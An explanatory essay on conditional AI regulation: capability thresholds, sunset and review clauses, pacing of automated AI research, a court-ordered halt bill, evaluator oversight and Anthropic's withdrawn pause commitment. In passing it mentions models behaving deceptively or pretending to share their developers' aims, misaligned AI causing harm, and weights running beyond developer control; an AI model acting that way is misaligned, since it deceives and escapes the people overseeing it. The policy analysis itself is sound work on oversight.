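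If a model crossed the threshold, its developer could offer it only in ways that reliably kept this help from a determined user, and would have to protect the weights from terrorists. A developer that couldn't do both would not be allowed to release or even store the model until the safeguards were ready.

The most direct test would be to ask novices to make a real weapon, but nobody can run it, so testers use easier tasks such as answering biology questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold.

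Conditional rules can take other forms. A legislature can give an official or a court a standby power to take drastic action, but only after finding that a stated danger exists. Someone still has to decide to use the power, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to apply automatically. Other rules impose stricter requirements at each new threshold. Anthropic built its voluntary safety policy this way in 2023, and in 2026 it promised to publish proposals for a similar "regulatory ladder" for governments.

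A sunset clause does the opposite. The rule takes effect now and expires unless the legislature renews it. This suits people who think AI will probably advance quickly but recognize they might be wrong. Legislators may, however, renew the rule out of habit. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

A review clause only requires someone to reconsider the rule on a schedule. In comments on a draft California report, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) recommended periodic reviews by a designated body with enough information and expertise to update the rules. It also recommended a clause stating the law's purpose.

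### How much does the condition save?

In the earlier invented example, adding mandatory testing to existing capacity gained 60 in the early world and lost 15 in the late one. Suppose the government instead passes a mandate that starts only when AI crosses a threshold. Monitoring subtracts 2 in either world. In the late world, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which would cause the full loss. In the early world, a good trigger has a 70% chance of working in time, and a poor one has a 30% chance.

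| Rule | Expected payoff, early | Expected payoff, late | Worthwhile if the chance of the early world is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate mandate | 60 | −15 | 20% |
| Conditional mandate, good trigger | 40 | −3.5 | 8% |
| Conditional mandate, poor trigger | 16 | −3.5 | 18% |

With a good trigger, many more people should support the rule. But the conditional mandate may start too late, so the immediate one has the higher expected payoff for anyone who puts the chance of the early world above about 37%. With a poor trigger, that threshold falls to 21%, so the condition is hardly worth including.

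Conditional rules are therefore most useful to people who think early arrival is possible but not very likely. Someone who thinks it is more likely than not should prefer the immediate rule, unless only the conditional one can pass.

### Pacing automated research

In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan apply the idea to AI that does AI research. They thought the word "pacing" in the July 2026 employees' letter was too vague, so they gave it a conditional meaning. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to making models safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading the use of existing AI. For example, researchers might stop using a model to design its successor and instead use it to repair open-source software.

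Progress under this plan could still be much faster than it is today. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same word for a stricter policy, which controls when developers can build AI above a stated level of capability.

The full report for the Institute for Progress gives examples of possible thresholds, though not as proposals. One is models improving faster than a set rate. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A third is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI causes a set amount of harm.

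If advanced AI arrives late, this plan would only require CAISI to spend some staff time writing guidelines, and companies would carry on as before. A false alarm would waste some effort, but the researchers who changed jobs would still be doing useful work.

It's much less clear that pacing would work in the early world. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a shift in resources. The guidelines would have to explain how to make the shift, and nobody would have to follow them exactly. Fist and Khan also don't specify how long policymakers would have to decide. They think automated research might produce jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day. If jumps came weekly and officials took six months to agree on a response, 26 jumps would happen in the meantime.

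### A court-ordered halt

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would give a federal judge standby power to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models, CNA reported. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department could then go to court.

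Even if AI advanced slowly, the bill would burden developers, who would have to test their models, publish the findings and engage evaluators. The halt provision would add almost no burden if no judge ever ordered a halt. It might even save companies money compared with the present situation. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, no law had set out in advance when it would do so. The Institute for Law & AI described the result as a de facto licensing regime and argued that federal legislation was urgently necessary.

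If AI advances quickly, the bill might act too late. The 72 hours begin only when an assessment ends. If evaluators assessed models every six months, the interval Anthropic proposed for developers' own risk reports, a danger that appeared just after one assessment might go unreported for more than six months. By the time harm is imminent, someone may also have stolen the weights, or the model may be running on computers its developer doesn't control. An order to the developer wouldn't stop those copies.

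Rapid progress alone wouldn't trigger a halt either, because the draft bill leaves out automated AI research. The bill could compel a company to stop only once a disaster was close. Pacing would respond to fast progress, but it wouldn't be binding.

Anthropic's June framework suggested a faster procedure, in which an emergency order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This sunset clause for a single decision seems well suited to a world where AI advances quickly, since a mistaken halt would end without anyone having to admit the mistake.

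### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A model that fails a test may pass it with better prompts, further training or extra tools. He also warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

Slow tests make this worse. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

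A buffer helps if progress is fairly smooth. Suppose that testing a model, deciding what to do and installing safeguards takes seven months, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. The threshold then has to be half the dangerous length. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, the threshold has to be a quarter of that length, and if the response also takes twice as long, a sixteenth. A threshold that low would catch many harmless models, which brings back the late-world costs that the condition was supposed to avoid.

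No buffer will help if one new model goes from well below the threshold to well above it. A government that fears such jumps needs some protections already in place before any test result, such as reasonable lab security.

### Who decides that AI has crossed the line?

Anthropic's safety policy would have required a pause or slowdown if a model crossed one of the higher thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky, who was working on the policy by early 2026, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, 2026). He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked the incentive.

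Outside evaluators reduce this problem, although a company may look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high.

A government can also have too much control over the measurement. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the secret threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no outside experts can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres do the assessments, since they don't depend on AI developers for money.

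Thresholds can also become outdated, or seem outdated to people who find them inconvenient. Anthropic's policy once had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that in February 2026 the company kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is so young, but outsiders can't plan around a threshold that a company keeps changing.

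*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that people writing such rules in 2020 might have called for a halt if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post recommends a pause now. Researchers may have learned since 2020 which behaviours are truly dangerous, but thresholds achieve nothing if people find a reason to raise each one that AI reaches.

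Agreeing on a threshold may be easier than agreeing that AI has crossed it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes a two-day workshop in 2025 where 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and government reached general agreement on two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 sound like the Institute for Progress's encryption example, but the methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks are efficient enough to count.

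### Someone has to be measuring already

Even a dormant rule takes work, because the people who would trigger it need to start years earlier. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that the existing evidence on automated AI research isn't good enough to measure or forecast the trend, that most of it comes from patchy voluntary disclosures, and that new transparency laws don't focus on automated AI research.

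Proponents acknowledge the gap. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that their version of pacing will be "impossible to implement" without preparation now. They add that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing" if nobody can verify what kind of research a data centre is doing, because governments couldn't restrict only the dangerous research. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist, but its framework would require developers to start engaging evaluators within six months of a law's enactment.

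If Congress passed a conditional law in 2027 and work on the measuring office began only then, the three-year lead time used earlier means that nobody could reliably trigger the law before 2030. Governments should therefore fund the measurement immediately, even if every other part of the rule is conditional. That makes third-party testing, which is on Clark's no-regret list, more valuable than its direct benefits suggest.

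### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't say when this would happen, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". On 24 February 2026 the company removed the commitment. It kept the protections it already had, but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it could change.

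Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the biological risk from its models was either low or high, so crossing a threshold hadn't persuaded others to act. Second, the federal government had done little about safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

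Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that other companies would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. He thought that without compelling evidence of danger, people would mostly see the pause as "crying wolf". He therefore feared that pausing could damage credibility, as Clark feared a loud warning would.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He still thought it better to abandon the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that anyone who breaks a promise should answer for it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to anything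 if it can change the commitment at any time.

The promise was weaker than many people believed. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the new, weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic is mostly evaluating itself.

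The policy did have some effect while it was practical for Anthropic to follow. Karnofsky thinks the safeguards against weapons misuse that the company introduced in May 2025 would have been easier to get around without it. The company then removed the most demanding requirement before it applied, at a time when its leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. This is only one company's record, but it suggests that voluntary if-then commitments can produce moderate safeguards and that a pause needs a law that also binds competitors. Legislatures can repeal laws, but less easily than a company can revise its own policy.

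Mowshowitz also wrote that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He hadn't said how long an "extended" pause had to be, so it isn't clear whether this delay counts.

### Giving a warning the same structure

Advocates can make the same kind of promise about their own warnings by giving a probability and a range of dates, and saying what evidence would change their minds. If what they warned about doesn't happen in that period, listeners can then treat this as information about the risk rather than as a broken promise.

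Forecasters already make conditional predictions about AI. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated what would follow from several hypothetical test results. For example, they estimated how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. People who disagree about whether AI will pass such a test can still agree about what passing would mean.

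Here is an invented warning in the usual form:

> By the end of 2028, criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network. Congress must act now.

And here is a conditional version:

> We think there is a 25% chance that, by the end of 2028, criminals without expert hackers will use AI to shut down a hospital network for at least a day. If this ever happens, the first case will probably come between 2027 and 2033. In December 2027, independent testers should try the best public models on a copy of a hospital's network. If any model can shut it down without expert help, we will raise our 2028 estimate to 50%. If none can, we will lower it to 12.5% and stop asking for emergency rules. Hospitals should keep offline backups either way, because criminals already attack hospitals.

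The advocate can check that these numbers are consistent. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by the chance of each test result. If the models have a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the average is

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 12.5%) = 25%.

An advocate who would raise the estimate after a success must therefore be willing to lower it after a failure.

If 2028 ends without such an attack, the first warning is wrong. The second implied a 75% chance of no attack, so a reasonable listener should think only slightly less of the advocate. The test also gives the listener useful evidence a year earlier.

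The conditional version is longer and less vivid. A journalist may report only that AI could shut down hospitals by 2028, so it helps to put the probability in the same sentence as the harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials remember the conditions, although the students in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game made better decisions when they saw the odds. Advocates may be tempted to change the test after seeing the result, so someone else should run it and announce the outcome.

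An advocate can make a policy depend on the same condition, for example by proposing a law that makes testing mandatory once any model passes the hospital test. An official could support the law even if they think the advocate's 25% estimate is much too high.
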